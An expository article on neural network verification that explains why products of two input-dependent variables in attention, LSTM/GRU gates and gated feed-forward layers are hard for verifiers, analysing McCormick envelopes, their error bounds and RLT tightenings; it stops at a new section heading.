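# Products of Variables in Attention and Gated Units as Nonconvex Constraints in Neural Network Verification

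## Where neural networks multiply two variables, and why verifiers find it difficult

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in some set, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tried. A typical claim is that an image classifier's answer stays the same when each pixel changes by up to a small amount. A verifier is a program that tries to prove such a claim or find an input that refutes it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) observes that most verification methods assume a special class of network. Typically, the only nonlinear part of such a network is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(0, x).

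Many widely used networks contain another kind of nonlinearity. Attention layers, LSTM and GRU recurrent cells, and gated feed-forward layers all multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. A verifier must then handle the equation $z = xy$ with only an interval for each of $x$ and $y$. This equation is called a product constraint or bilinear constraint, and $x$ and $y$ are its operands. Multiplying by a trained weight doesn't cause this difficulty, because the weight is fixed and the operation is therefore linear.

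### The verification problem

Write $f$ for the network, $C$ for the set of allowed inputs and $h(x)$ for a number, computed from $f(x)$, that is positive exactly when the output is acceptable. The verifier has to settle whether

$$\min_{x \in C} h(x) > 0.$$

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, pose the problem in this form. For a classifier with correct class $c$, $h(x) = \min_{i \neq c}\,(f_c(x) - f_i(x))$ is the margin by which the correct class beats its closest rival, and $C$ is the set of all inputs within $\epsilon$ of a given input $x_0$ in every coordinate. Words do not vary continuously, so for text, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, instead let the embedding vectors of chosen words move within a ball of radius $\epsilon$. A binary search over $\epsilon$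 then yields the certified radius, the largest perturbation for which a method can prove that the prediction stays the same.

A verifier can give one of three answers, which *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) labels "holds", "violated" and "unknown". It is sound if the property holds whenever it answers "holds". It is complete if it never answers "unknown" and its "violated" answers are always correct. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines completeness slightly differently, as producing a proof or a counterexample within finite time for any network. This second definition is hard to meet for networks with products, and verifiers described as complete usually meet it only up to a numerical tolerance. Soundness can also fail in practice. According to *No Soundness in the Real World*, the solvers that complete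 methods rely on may include heuristics that break it.

Finding the exact minimum takes a lot of computation, so most methods search a relaxation instead, which is a larger set that contains every value the network can take and is easier to search. The minimum over the relaxation is never above the true one, so if it is positive, the property holds. If it is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the point where it occurs may lie in the part that the relaxation added. What a verifier can prove therefore depends on how much the relaxation adds.

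### Interval and linear bound propagation

Interval bound propagation, the relaxation that needs the least computation, keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. The limits of one layer form a box, a set in which each variable ranges independently over its own interval, and the method uses this box to compute the box of the next layer. If a layer computes $Wv + b$ and the box has centre $m$ and radius $r$ (half the width of each interval), the new centre is $Wm + b$ and the new radius is $|W|r$, with absolute values taken entry by entry. For an increasing activation function, the new limits are the function's values at the old limits. For a product of two variables, the limits are the smallest and largest of the four products of their endpoints. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) points out that the method takes about as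 much computation as two forward passes through the network.

The drawback of interval bound propagation is that it ignores relations between variables. Take $x$ in $[-1, 1]$ and $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x$. The true range of $h$ is $[0, 1]$, but interval bound propagation treats $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $x$ as unrelated, subtracts $[-1, 1]$ from $[0, 1]$, and returns $[-1, 2]$. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, concede that the bound "can be quite weak for general networks". They also show that suitable training can adapt a network so that the bound becomes tight, but this is little help to someone who has to verify a network that is already trained.

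Linear bound propagation keeps some of the relations. For each nonlinear operation $g$ with input $v$ in a known interval, it finds two linear functions that bracket it:

$$\underline{a}\,v + \underline{b} \;\le\; g(v) \;\le\; \overline{a}\,v + \overline{b}.$$

It then works backwards from $h$. At each layer it replaces each output with its lower bound where the output's coefficient is positive and its upper bound where the coefficient is negative. At the input, this leaves a single inequality $h(x) \ge A_0 x + c$ that holds on all of $C$. The minimum of the right-hand side over the $\epsilon$-box is $A_0 x_0 - \epsilon \lVert A_0 \rVert_1 + c$, where $\lVert A_0 \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. CROWN, a 2018 verifier for feed-forward networks, works this way.

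In the small example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \ge x$ gives $h \ge 0$, and the chord $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \le (x+1)/2$ gives $h \le (1-x)/2 \le 1$. Both limits are exact because $x$ is kept as a variable and part of it cancels. In a deep network, the errors from the many pairs of linear bounds add up, and the bounds depend on intervals computed in an earlier round of bounding. To handle a product in the same framework, a verifier needs two planes of the form $\alpha x + \beta y + \gamma$, one below $xy$ and one above it, over the box of operand values.

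### Products in attention

The Transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced, processes a sequence of vectors, one per token (a word or part of a word). An attention head applies three trained matrices to each vector and obtains a query $q_i$, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, of which queries and keys have dimension $d_k$. It then computes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j.$$

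The number $s_{ij}$ is the score. The middle formula is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Each score is a sum of $d_k$ products of a query entry and a key entry, and each output entry is a sum of products of a weight and a value entry.

In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the previous layer's output, so both factors in every product can vary. Shi and colleagues (2020) called this cross-nonlinearity and noted that feed-forward networks do not have it. They also treated the softmax division $x/y$ as a product, first bounding $1/y$ and then multiplying by $x$.

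The exception is when a token does not vary, so its query is constant and its scores are linear in the keys. Ataei (2026) builds on this difference in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, writing the score as $z_i^\top M z_j$, where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the two tokens and $M$ is a fixed matrix, and proving that certifying a head is NP-hard once the query and a key vary together in boxes. The exception rarely holds beyond the first layer, because an attention output at one position depends on all the positions it attends to, and a change to a single word soon affects the queries of the others.

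Even small models contain many products of variables. Vaswani and colleagues used 8 heads with queries, keys and values of dimension 64, which requires 512 products per pair of positions for the scores and another 512 for the outputs. A 20-token sentence therefore requires about 410,000 products in each encoder layer.

A verifier that bounds each attention weight separately discards the constraint that the weights sum to one. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, each weight lies in $[0.4, 0.6]$, and both value entries equal 10. The output is always 10, but interval arithmetic returns $[8, 12]$.

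### Products in LSTM and GRU cells

Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time and carry a state along. The long short-term memory cell (LSTM) controls its state with gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply other vectors entry by entry (written $\odot$). In the standard cell that Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, describe, the input gate $i_t$, forget gate $f_t$ and output gate $o_t$ are sigmoids of linear functions of the current input, the previous output and the cell state, and the block input $u_t$ is a tanh of a linear function of the current input and the previous output. The cell state $c_t$ and the output $h_t$ are

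$$c_t = i_t \odot u_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

That makes three products per unit and time step, and $h_t$ feeds every gate at the next step. In versions of the cell with "peephole" connections, the cell state also reaches the gates. These connections multiply it by trained weights, so they are linear and need no special treatment.

The sigmoid and tanh confine five of the six operands to fixed intervals. The sixth, $c_{t-1}$, has no fixed bound, but the cell state's magnitude grows by less than 1 per step because $|i_t u_t| < 1$ and $f_t < 1$, so it stays below $t$ after $t$ steps from zero. The product $f_t c_{t-1}$ was added to the design later, since the earliest LSTM had no forget gate and only added to its state.

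The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler relative, which Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, proposed. With a reset gate $r_t$, an update gate $g_t$ and trained matrices $W$ and $U$, its equations are

$$\tilde h_t = \tanh\big(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1})\big), \qquad h_t = g_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - g_t) \odot \tilde h_t.$$

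The new state is a weighted average of the old state and the candidate $\tilde h_t$, so a GRU state that starts in $[-1, 1]$ stays there. Interval bound propagation also fails to capture this, because it treats $g_t$ and $1 - g_t$ as unrelated numbers in $[0, 1]$ and returns $[-2, 2]$ after a single step. Writing the update as $\tilde h_t + g_t \odot (h_{t-1} - \tilde h_t)$ removes one product, but both factors in the remaining product still depend on $h_{t-1}$.

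### Products in gated feed-forward layers

Between its attention layers the original Transformer had ordinary ReLU layers, $\max(0, xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$, in which the only multiplications are by trained weights. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced them with gated layers of the form

$$\big(g(xW) \odot xV\big)\,W_2.$$

Here $x$ is the vector at one position, and $W$, $V$ and $W_2$ are trained matrices. The layer's name depends on $g$. A sigmoid gives the gated linear unit (GLU), which Dauphin and colleagues introduced in 2016, and using no function gives the bilinear layer. ReLU, GELU and Swish give ReGLU, GEGLU and SwiGLU, where $\mathrm{Swish}(t) = t\,\sigma(t)$ and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. At equal parameter count, Shazeer measured a held-out log-perplexity (lower is better) of 1.636 for SwiGLU and 1.677 for the plain ReLU layer. *The Devil is in the Condition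 Numbers* (2026) reports that SwiGLU has since become a standard component of open language models, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. A verifier for current language models must therefore handle products in both the attention and the feed-forward half of every block.

The sigmoid is the only one of these gates with an upper limit. In SwiGLU, both operands can be large, and both are functions of the same vector $x$.

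The table lists the products together with the activation function, if any, that confines each operand. Every operand in it depends on the input.

| Layer | Product | First operand | Second operand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score | query × key | none | none |
| Attention output | weight × value | softmax, (0, 1), sum 1 | none |
| LSTM cell state | input gate × block input | sigmoid, (0, 1) | tanh, (−1, 1) |
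| LSTM cell state | forget gate × previous cell state | sigmoid, (0, 1) | none |
| LSTM output | output gate × tanh of cell state | sigmoid, (0, 1) | tanh, (−1, 1) |
| GRU candidate | reset gate × previous state | sigmoid, (0, 1) | [−1, 1] by averaging |
| GRU state | update gate × previous state | sigmoid, (0, 1) | [−1, 1] by averaging |
| GRU state | (1 − update gate) × candidate | sigmoid, (0, 1) | tanh, (−1, 1) |
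| Gated feed-forward | $g(xW)$ × $xV$ | sigmoid in GLU, otherwise no upper limit | none |

### Why the methods for ReLU do not carry over

A ReLU consists of two linear pieces joined at zero. Once the sign of its input is fixed, the unit is linear and either passes the input on (the active case) or returns 0 (the inactive case). A network with $n$ ReLUs therefore splits into at most $2^n$ linear problems, and solving them all gives the exact answer.

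*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) builds a complete verifier on this fact and applies it to 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs. Checking all $2^{300}$ cases would be infeasible, and the paper proves that the problem is NP-complete, but in practice most cases never arise. After the verifier split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tightened bounds often fixed the sign of all the others. For one property, Reluplex finished the proof on 41 networks and timed out on 4. It used about 1.5 million splits in total, and the deepest chain of nested splits averaged 47.

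The linear problems at the bottom of this search belong to linear real arithmetic, which permits multiplication only if one factor is a constant. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) makes the completeness of a logical encoding depend on whether every function in the network can be expressed in that arithmetic. A ReLU can be, with a case distinction, but the product of two variables cannot.

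Splitting cannot repair this. The graph of $z = xy$ is a saddle: along the line $x = y$ it is the upward parabola $x^2$, and along $x = -y$ the downward parabola $-x^2$. Around any point $(x_0, y_0)$,

$$xy = x_0 y + y_0 x - x_0 y_0 + (x - x_0)(y - y_0).$$

The first three terms are linear, and the last is the original saddle moved to the new centre. On a box with radii $r_x$ and $r_y$ around that centre, the last term takes every value between $-r_x r_y$ and $r_x r_y$. Halving both intervals shrinks this range to a quarter, but no finite number of halvings removes the term. Fixing signs makes a ReLU linear, but it does not make a product linear. In a ReGLU layer, the output is zero when the ReLU is inactive, but when it is active the output is $(xW) \odot (xV)$, which is as curved as the original product.

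Subdividing into small enough boxes can still prove a property whose true minimum margin is positive, provided the relaxation error vanishes as the boxes shrink. If the minimum is exactly zero, the subdivision may never end, whereas checking the finite list of ReLU cases would decide whether the property holds. This is why verifiers use a numerical tolerance.

The constraint $z = xy$ is not convex, which makes the problem hard to solve without splitting. A set is convex if it contains the segment between any two of its points, and efficient solvers for linear and conic programs depend on convexity. With $x$ and $y$ in $[-1, 1]$, the points $(1, 1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1, 1)$ both satisfy $z = xy$, but their midpoint $(0, 0, 1)$ does not. The points $(1, -1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1, -1)$ also satisfy the equation, and their midpoint is $(0, 0, -1)$. Any convex relaxation on this box must therefore admit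 every value of $z$ from $-1$ to $1$ at $x = y = 0$, where the true product is 0. The smallest convex set that contains the graph of $z = xy$ over a box is the McCormick envelope (1976), which is defined by four linear inequalities.

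## The McCormick envelope and the size of its error

The envelope comes from global optimization, the search for the lowest value of a function that may have many local minima. *Computability of global solutions to factorable nonconvex programs* (McCormick, 1976) describes a procedure that turns such a problem into a convex relaxation in order to rule out regions where the global minimum cannot lie. The procedure handles factorable functions, which are built from sums, products and functions of a single variable. Attention layers and gated cells are factorable.

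### The four inequalities

Let $x$ lie in $[l_x, u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y, u_y]$, with widths $w_x$ and $w_y$. The differences $x - l_x$, $u_x - x$, $y - l_y$ and $u_y - y$ are never negative, so the product of an $x$-difference and a $y$-difference is never negative either. Multiplying out the first such pair gives

$$(x - l_x)(y - l_y) = xy - l_y x - l_x y + l_x l_y \ge 0.$$

Writing $z$ for $xy$ and moving the linear terms to the other side turns this into a lower bound on $z$. The other three pairs yield one more lower bound and two upper bounds:

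$$\begin{aligned}
z &\ge l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y, & \qquad z &\ge u_y x + u_x y - u_x u_y,\\
z &\le u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y, & \qquad z &\le l_y x + u_x y - u_x l_y.
\end{aligned}$$

On the unit square they become $z \ge 0$, $z \ge x + y - 1$, $z \le x$ and $z \le y$.

Al-Khayyal and Falk (1983), in *Jointly Constrained Biconvex Programming*, proved that these inequalities describe the convex hull of the graph of $z = xy$ over the box, which is the smallest convex set containing the graph. For fixed $y$ the product is linear in $x$, so every point of the surface lies on a straight segment between a point above the edge $x = l_x$ and a point above the edge $x = u_x$. The surface is also straight above those two edges, so each endpoint of the segment lies on a line between two corner points of the surface. The surface therefore lies inside the tetrahedron whose vertices are its four corner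 points. The first plane agrees with $xy$ wherever $x = l_x$ or $y = l_y$, so it passes through every corner except the one at $(u_x, u_y)$. Each of the other planes also passes through three corners, so the four planes contain the faces of the tetrahedron and the four inequalities define it. Any convex set that contains the surface contains its four corners, and therefore the tetrahedron.

The envelope is a tetrahedron, so its highest and lowest points are vertices. By itself, it therefore gives $z$ the same interval as interval bound propagation. It gives tighter bounds only when a later operation combines $z$ with $x$ or $y$. Suppose a forget gate $f$ and a cell state $c$ both lie in $[0, 1]$, and the verifier needs to bound the change in state, $fc - c$. Interval arithmetic gives $[-1, 1]$. With $z = fc$, the envelope includes the inequality $z \le c$, so it gives $[-1, 0]$, the true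 range.

### How large the gap is

The gap between the product and each plane equals the expression used to derive that plane. For the two lower planes, the gaps are $(x - l_x)(y - l_y)$ and $(u_x - x)(u_y - y)$. Let $a = (x - l_x)/w_x$ and $b = (y - l_y)/w_y$ be the position inside the box, expressed as fractions between 0 and 1. The gaps are then $w_x w_y\,ab$ and $w_x w_y\,(1-a)(1-b)$.

If a verifier keeps both planes, the gap at each point is the smaller of the two. Since $a(1-a)$ and $b(1-b)$ are each at most $1/4$, the product of the two gaps is at most $(w_x w_y)^2/16$, so the smaller gap is at most $w_x w_y/4$, which it reaches at the centre of the box. In terms of the radii, this maximum is $r_x r_y$, the size of the term that remained after expanding $xy$ around the centre. If the verifier keeps only the first plane, the gap can be as large as $w_x w_y$, at the corner $(u_x, u_y)$.

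On the unit square, $xy$ averages $1/4$ and the lower envelope $\max(0, x + y - 1)$ averages $1/6$, so the average gap with both planes is $1/12$. With the plane $z = 0$ alone, the average gap is $1/4$. The upper side has the same gaps by symmetry. Ploussard, Usis and colleagues (2026) get the same numbers in *When MILP Beats QP* while studying piecewise-linear approximations of products. They show that $|xy|$ has maximum $\rho^2/4$ and average $\rho^2/12$ on the diamond $|x| + |y| \le \rho$. For $\rho = 1$, the quarter of this diamond with $x, y \ge 0$ is the half of the unit square where the lower envelope is zero and the gap is $xy$ itself.

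| Lower bound on $xy$ | Largest gap | Where | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both planes | $w_x w_y/4$ | centre | $w_x w_y/12$ |
| One plane | $w_x w_y$ | one corner | $w_x w_y/4$ |
| Equal mixture of the two planes | $w_x w_y/2$ | two opposite corners | $w_x w_y/4$ |

The last two rows have the same average, as does every mixture of the two planes. The average of a linear function over a box is its value at the centre. Both lower planes equal the product at the corners $(l_x, u_y)$ and $(u_x, l_y)$. The centre is the midpoint of these corners, so the planes and all their mixtures have the same value there. No valid lower plane can be higher at the centre, because it would then exceed the product at one of the two corners. The average gap is therefore no basis for choosing between the candidates. By this measure, infinitely many other pairs of planes are as good as the pair in Shi and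 colleagues' transformer verifier, which they call optimal.

Their largest gaps do differ, sometimes considerably. On $[-1, 1]^2$, the first lower plane is $-x - y - 1$, which falls to $-3$ at $(1, 1)$, although the product never goes below $-1$. A verifier using only this plane would get a looser lower bound than interval arithmetic gives. The equal mixture of the two lower planes is the constant $-1$ on this box, so it gives the same bound as interval arithmetic but does not capture how $z$ depends on $x$ and $y$.

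Given the figures in the table, a linear programming solver should keep both planes, since each is just one more constraint. Linear bound propagation, however, needs a single linear function per side. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, explain that carrying the larger of two planes through the network makes the number of planes grow exponentially. With 64 products in one score, the sum of the 64 maxima is already the maximum of $2^{64}$ linear functions.

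Every entry in the table contains the factor $w_x w_y$. Ploussard and colleagues find the same scaling for their approximation, and note that the error has no finite bound unless both operands have finite limits. In an LSTM, the interval of a sigmoid gate has width at most 1 and that of a tanh at most 2, so the envelope of their product has an error of at most $1/2$. For queries and keys, the error depends entirely on the intervals the verifier has already computed for them.

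The gap also vanishes along the edges of the box. *Gradient Methods for Scalable Multi-value Electricity Network Expansion Planning* (2024) relies on this property in power-grid planning, noting that the envelope meets the product where the variables reach their limits. If one operand can only be 0 or 1, the envelope is exact at both values, and the product constraint becomes linear constraints with one binary variable. If the verifier can prove that a gate is nearly open or nearly shut, its range is narrow, so its product adds little error.

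### Sums of products

A score adds up many products, and relaxing each one separately could in principle lose more than the individual gaps suggest. For a single dot product with independent operands it doesn't. Al-Khayyal (1986), in *Jointly Constrained Bilinear Programming*, states that the convex envelope of $x \cdot y$ over a box is

$$\sum_i \max\big(l_{y,i}\,x_i + l_{x,i}\,y_i - l_{x,i}l_{y,i},\;\; u_{y,i}\,x_i + u_{x,i}\,y_i - u_{x,i}u_{y,i}\big),$$

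which is the sum of the separate lower envelopes.

No convex lower bound on the dot product is higher than the sum of the lower envelopes of its terms. To see why, fix a point $(x, y)$. For each $i$, independently choose a random corner of the $i$-th rectangle so that the corner's average position is $(x_i, y_i)$ and the average product is the value of the lower envelope there. Such a choice exists because the lower envelope is the lower boundary of the convex hull of the corner points. The resulting vectors average to $(x, y)$, and their dot products average to the sum of the lower envelopes. A convex function that stays below the dot product cannot exceed this average at $(x, y)$. The same argument shows that no concave upper bound is lower than the sum of the upper envelopes.

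If all operand intervals have width $w$, the gap at the centre for one attention score, after division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, is $\sqrt{d_k}\,w^2/4$ on each side. For $d_k = 64$ this equals $2w^2$, so intervals of width $0.5$ give an error of $0.5$ in the score, which can change the exponential in the softmax by a factor of about $1.65$. No convex relaxation that uses only the intervals of the queries and keys can reduce this error.

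Separate McCormick envelopes can be exact even when products share an operand. In *Bounding the gap between the McCormick relaxation and the convex hull*, Boland, Dey and colleagues (2015) represent a sum of products as a graph with a node for each variable and an edge for each product. If the graph has no cycles, the separate envelopes give the exact hull, whatever the coefficients. The graph of a dot product has no cycles because its edges are unconnected. The GRU update $g\,h + (1-g)\,\tilde h$, with gate $g$, old state $h$ and candidate $\tilde h$, contains the products $gh$ and $g\tilde h$. Their edges meet only at $g$, so this graph has no cycles either.

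The McCormick relaxation of the GRU update is tighter when the update is written with two products, $gh + (1-g)\tilde h$, than with one. Let $g$ lie in $[0, 1]$ and let $h$ and $\tilde h$ lie in $[-1, 1]$. The envelopes of the two products contain the inequalities $gh \le g$ and $(1-g)\tilde h \le 1 - g$. Adding them shows that the new state is at most 1, and the lower planes show that it is at least $-1$. Interval bound propagation lost this averaging property. The one-product form, $\tilde h + g\,(h - \tilde h)$, treats $d = h - \tilde h$ as an operand in $[-2, 2]$. At $g = 1/2$ and $h = \tilde h = 1$, the difference $d$ is 0, but the envelope allows $gd$ to be as large as 1, so the relaxation admits a new state of 2. Using one product instead of two doubles the range of the new state from $[-1, 1]$ to $[-2, 2]$.

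### Operands that depend on the same input

All the exactness results so far assume that the variables range independently over their intervals. In a network the operands are usually functions of the same input. The simplest case is $t \cdot t$ with $t$ in $[-1, 1]$. Treated as a product of two operands in $[-1, 1]$, it obeys

$$z \ge -2t - 1, \qquad z \ge 2t - 1, \qquad z \le 1,$$

because the two upper planes coincide when $x = y = t$. At $t = 0$ the lower planes allow $z = -1$. The relaxation thus gives the range $[-1, 1]$, although a square never falls below 0. The lower planes have become the tangents to the parabola at the ends of the interval. A tangent at $t = 0$ would be just as valid and would remove the error at that point, but the derivation of the envelope cannot produce it, since it never uses the fact that the operands are equal.

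The envelope's upper bound is loose when one operand rises as the other falls. For $z = t(1 - t)$ with $t$ in $[0, 1]$, the envelope gives $z \le \min(t, 1 - t)$ and therefore a range of $[0, 1/2]$. The true range is $[0, 1/4]$, and interval arithmetic gives $[0, 1]$.

For operands that are linear functions of the same vector, one can calculate the loss exactly in a simple setting. Let an input change $v$ range over a ball of radius $\epsilon$, and let the operands change by $c \cdot v$ and $d \cdot v$ with fixed vectors $c$ and $d$. The curved part of the product is $(c \cdot v)(d \cdot v)$, which ranges over

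$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\big(c \cdot d - \lVert c\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert\big) \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\big(c \cdot d + \lVert c\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert\big),$$

an interval of width $\epsilon^2 \lVert c\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert$. If the verifier knows only the operands' separate intervals, it must allow everything from $-\epsilon^2 \lVert c\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert$ to $\epsilon^2 \lVert c\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert$, which is twice as wide whatever the angle between $c$ and $d$. When the two vectors point the same way, this reproduces the example of the square.

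A factor of two would be tolerable, but the loss in a sum of products has no such limit, because shared inputs can make terms cancel. For example, if $x_1 = y_2 = s$ and $y_1 = x_2 = t$, then $x_1 y_1 - x_2 y_2 = st - ts = 0$ for every input. With $s$ and $t$ in $[-1, 1]$, the separate envelopes still allow any value from $-2$ to $2$ at $s = t = 0$.

Some tighter product rules use more than the operand intervals. *Multi-Variate McCormick Relaxations* (2012) extends McCormick's composition rule to outer functions of several variables, which gives a relaxation for the product of two functions that is at least as tight as the one from the 1976 rule and often tighter. This improves the relaxation of each product separately but does not restore a cancellation between different products.

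### The general form x′My

A score can also be written in terms of the two tokens, instead of the query and key, as $x^\top M y$. Every entry of $x$ then multiplies every entry of $y$, with a coefficient from $M$. The graph with an edge for each product has many cycles, so the separate envelopes may be looser than the hull even if all entries are independent.

A case with four variables already shows it. Let $q_1, q_2, k_1, k_2$ lie in $[0, 1]$ and consider

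$$B = q_1 k_1 - q_1 k_2 + q_2 k_1 + q_2 k_2.$$

With all four variables at $1/2$, the separate envelopes allow $B$ to range from $-1/2$ to $3/2$, while the hull allows only $0$ to $1$. Luedtke, Namazifar and Linderoth use this example in *Some Results on the Strength of Relaxations of Multilinear Functions* to show that a single minus sign can double the gap. In attention, the same expression appears when a verifier bounds a combination of the four scores between two one-dimensional queries and two one-dimensional keys. The separate envelopes are exact for each score but loose for the combination.

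According to the abstract of the 2010 version, the gap between the upper and lower McCormick bounds is always within a constant factor of the gap between the upper and lower sides of the hull. The constant depends on the signs of the coefficients and on which variables multiply each other. Let $\chi$ be the smallest number of colours needed to colour the variables so that no product joins two variables of the same colour. If all coefficients are positive, Luedtke and colleagues prove that the separate envelopes are at most $2 - 2/\chi$ times as wide as the hull for even $\chi$, and $2 - 2/(\chi+1)$ times for odd $\chi$. Two colours suffice for $x^\top M y$, so the factor is then 1 and the relaxation is exact. With mixed signs, they prove only a factor of $n - 1$ for an even number $n$ of variables and $n$ for an odd number. The results carry over to arbitrary boxes, because shifting and scaling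 the variables adds only linear terms and leaves the signs of the coefficients unchanged.

They also measured the ratio on 4,000 random sums in seven variables. In one version all coefficients were $+1$, and in the other each was $-1$ with probability $1/4$.

| Colours needed | Proved limit, positive signs | Largest ratio, positive signs | Average ratio, mixed signs | Largest ratio, mixed signs |
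|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.111 | 2.000 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.500 | 1.706 | 2.250 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.500 | 1.902 | 2.500 |
| 5 | 1.667 | 1.667 | 2.051 | 2.600 |
| 6 | 1.667 | 1.667 | 2.205 | 3.000 |
| 7 | 1.75 | 1.750 | 2.294 | 3.000 |

The measured maximum equals the proved limit in every row for positive signs, but is far below the proved limit of 7 for mixed signs. This gap led the three researchers to ask whether a single constant might be a valid limit for every $n$.

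Boland and colleagues showed that no constant bounds the ratio of the separate envelopes' width to the hull's width for every number of variables $n$. If a sum contains every pair of $n$ variables with random coefficients $\pm 1$, this ratio is at least $\sqrt{n}/4$ at the centre of the box, with probability approaching 1 as $n$ grows. They also proved that the ratio is at most $600\sqrt{n}$ for any coefficients. The worst-case ratio therefore grows as $\sqrt{n}$, but the new upper bound improves on the older one of about $n$ only beyond 360,000 variables.

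Their lower bound applies to sums that contain all pairs. For $x^\top M y$, where $M$ is a large $m \times m$ matrix of random signs, the same counting argument gives a ratio of at least $\sqrt{m}/4$, or 2 for $m = 64$. A trained $M$ is not random, and neither paper tests one, so this ratio indicates how the loss can grow but does not measure the loss in attention.

The same paper shows that the separate envelopes are exact if and only if every cycle in the graph contains an even number of positive and an even number of negative coefficients. For a matrix $M$ without zeros, this means that flipping the signs of whole rows and columns can make all its entries positive. Only one in 16 of the $3 \times 3$ sign patterns meets this condition, and the share falls rapidly as the matrix grows. Luedtke and colleagues prove that removing terms from a sum never increases the difference between the McCormick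 gap and the hull gap, so the separate envelopes tend to lose less tightness when $M$ is sparse than when it is dense.

A verifier can avoid the cycles within a score by first computing intervals for the query and key entries and then relaxing their dot product. This relaxation is exact for those intervals, but the intervals do not capture how the entries of one query depend on the same token.

McCormick's procedure handles a product of three factors, such as $t\,\sigma(t)\,v$ in a SwiGLU unit, by multiplying two factors, giving the result its own variable and interval, and then multiplying by the third. According to Luedtke and colleagues, this yields the exact hull if every factor's interval starts at 0 or if every interval is symmetric around 0. In other cases the error can be arbitrarily large. In their example, all three factors lie in $[1, u]$. For $u = 3$, at the point $(2, 3, 1)$,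 the hull allows only the true value 6, but multiplying the second and third factors first allows every value from 4 to 8.

### Multiplying further constraints

The McCormick envelope comes from multiplying pairs of variable bounds. The reformulation-linearization technique (RLT), which Adams and Sherali first proposed for bilinear problems with binary variables, multiplies other constraints as well. Bestuzheva, Gleixner and Achterberg (2022), in *Efficient Separation of RLT Cuts for Implicit and Explicit Bilinear Terms*, describe the version for products of two variables. It multiplies a linear constraint on the variables by a non-negative difference such as $x - l_x$, then replaces each product that already has its own variable with that variable. It bounds any remaining square below by a tangent and above by a secant, and bounds any other remaining product by its McCormick envelope. This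 gives a new linear inequality that every true solution satisfies but a solution of the current relaxation may violate.

The technique repairs the example of the square. Treat $t \cdot t$ as $xy$ with the extra constraint $x - y = 0$, and multiply this constraint by $x + 1$, which is never negative on $[-1, 1]$:

$$x^2 - xy + x - y = 0.$$

The linear terms cancel because $x = y$, and writing $z$ for $xy$ leaves $z = x^2$. The tangent to $x^2$ at 0 gives $z \ge 0$, and the secant gives $z \le 1$, so the relaxation now returns the true range, $[0, 1]$. The range is tighter because the verifier gave the solver the equality $x = y$ and multiplied it into the product. Adding $x = y$ without the multiplication leaves the lower bound on $z$ at $-1$, since $x = y = 0$, $z = -1$ still satisfies all four McCormick inequalities.

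Multiplying three differences at a time also closes the gap for the four-variable expression $B$. The expression

$$k_1(1-q_1)(1-k_2) + (1-k_1)\,q_1 k_2$$

is never negative on the unit box. When one multiplies it out, the terms with three factors cancel, and what remains is $q_1k_1 - q_1k_2 \le k_1 - k_1k_2$. The same step with $q_2$, $k_1$ and $k_2$ gives $q_2k_1 + q_2k_2 \le q_2 + k_1k_2$. Adding the two yields $B \le q_2 + k_1$, and a similar pair yields $B \ge q_2 + k_1 - 1$. At the centre these are the hull's limits of 1 and 0. The intermediate steps use $k_1 k_2$, a product of two keys that attention never computes.

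The extra computation comes from these added products. A single score with $d_k = 64$ has 128 operands and 64 products. Giving every pair of operands its own variable requires 8,128 products, or 8,256 with squares, and there are 341,376 triples. Multiplying a linear constraint by the two bound differences for each operand can also give 256 new inequalities. Bestuzheva and colleagues report that even in the bilinear case, the number of factors and inequalities can slow a solver considerably, partly because it must search for useful inequalities and partly because the linear programs become large. They therefore check signs first and skip any combination that cannot produce a violated inequality.

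The open-source solver SCIP limits the technique in another way. By default, it multiplies a constraint by a difference only if all the resulting products already have variables (*The SCIP Optimization Suite 8.0*, 2021). A verifier with this setting would not find the bound on $B$ through $k_1 k_2$ unless the model already contained that product.

Multiplying more and more factors gives successively tighter relaxations, which reach the convex hull for some classes of problems. One can also write the hull directly as the set of all weighted averages of the box's corners, but with $n$ variables this takes $2^n$ weights, or $2^{128}$ for the single score. *Extended formulations for convex hulls of graphs of bilinear functions* (2017) adds variables to describe the hull of a bilinear function with as few inequalities as possible.

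## The first bounds for LSTM and GRU gates, 2019 to 2021

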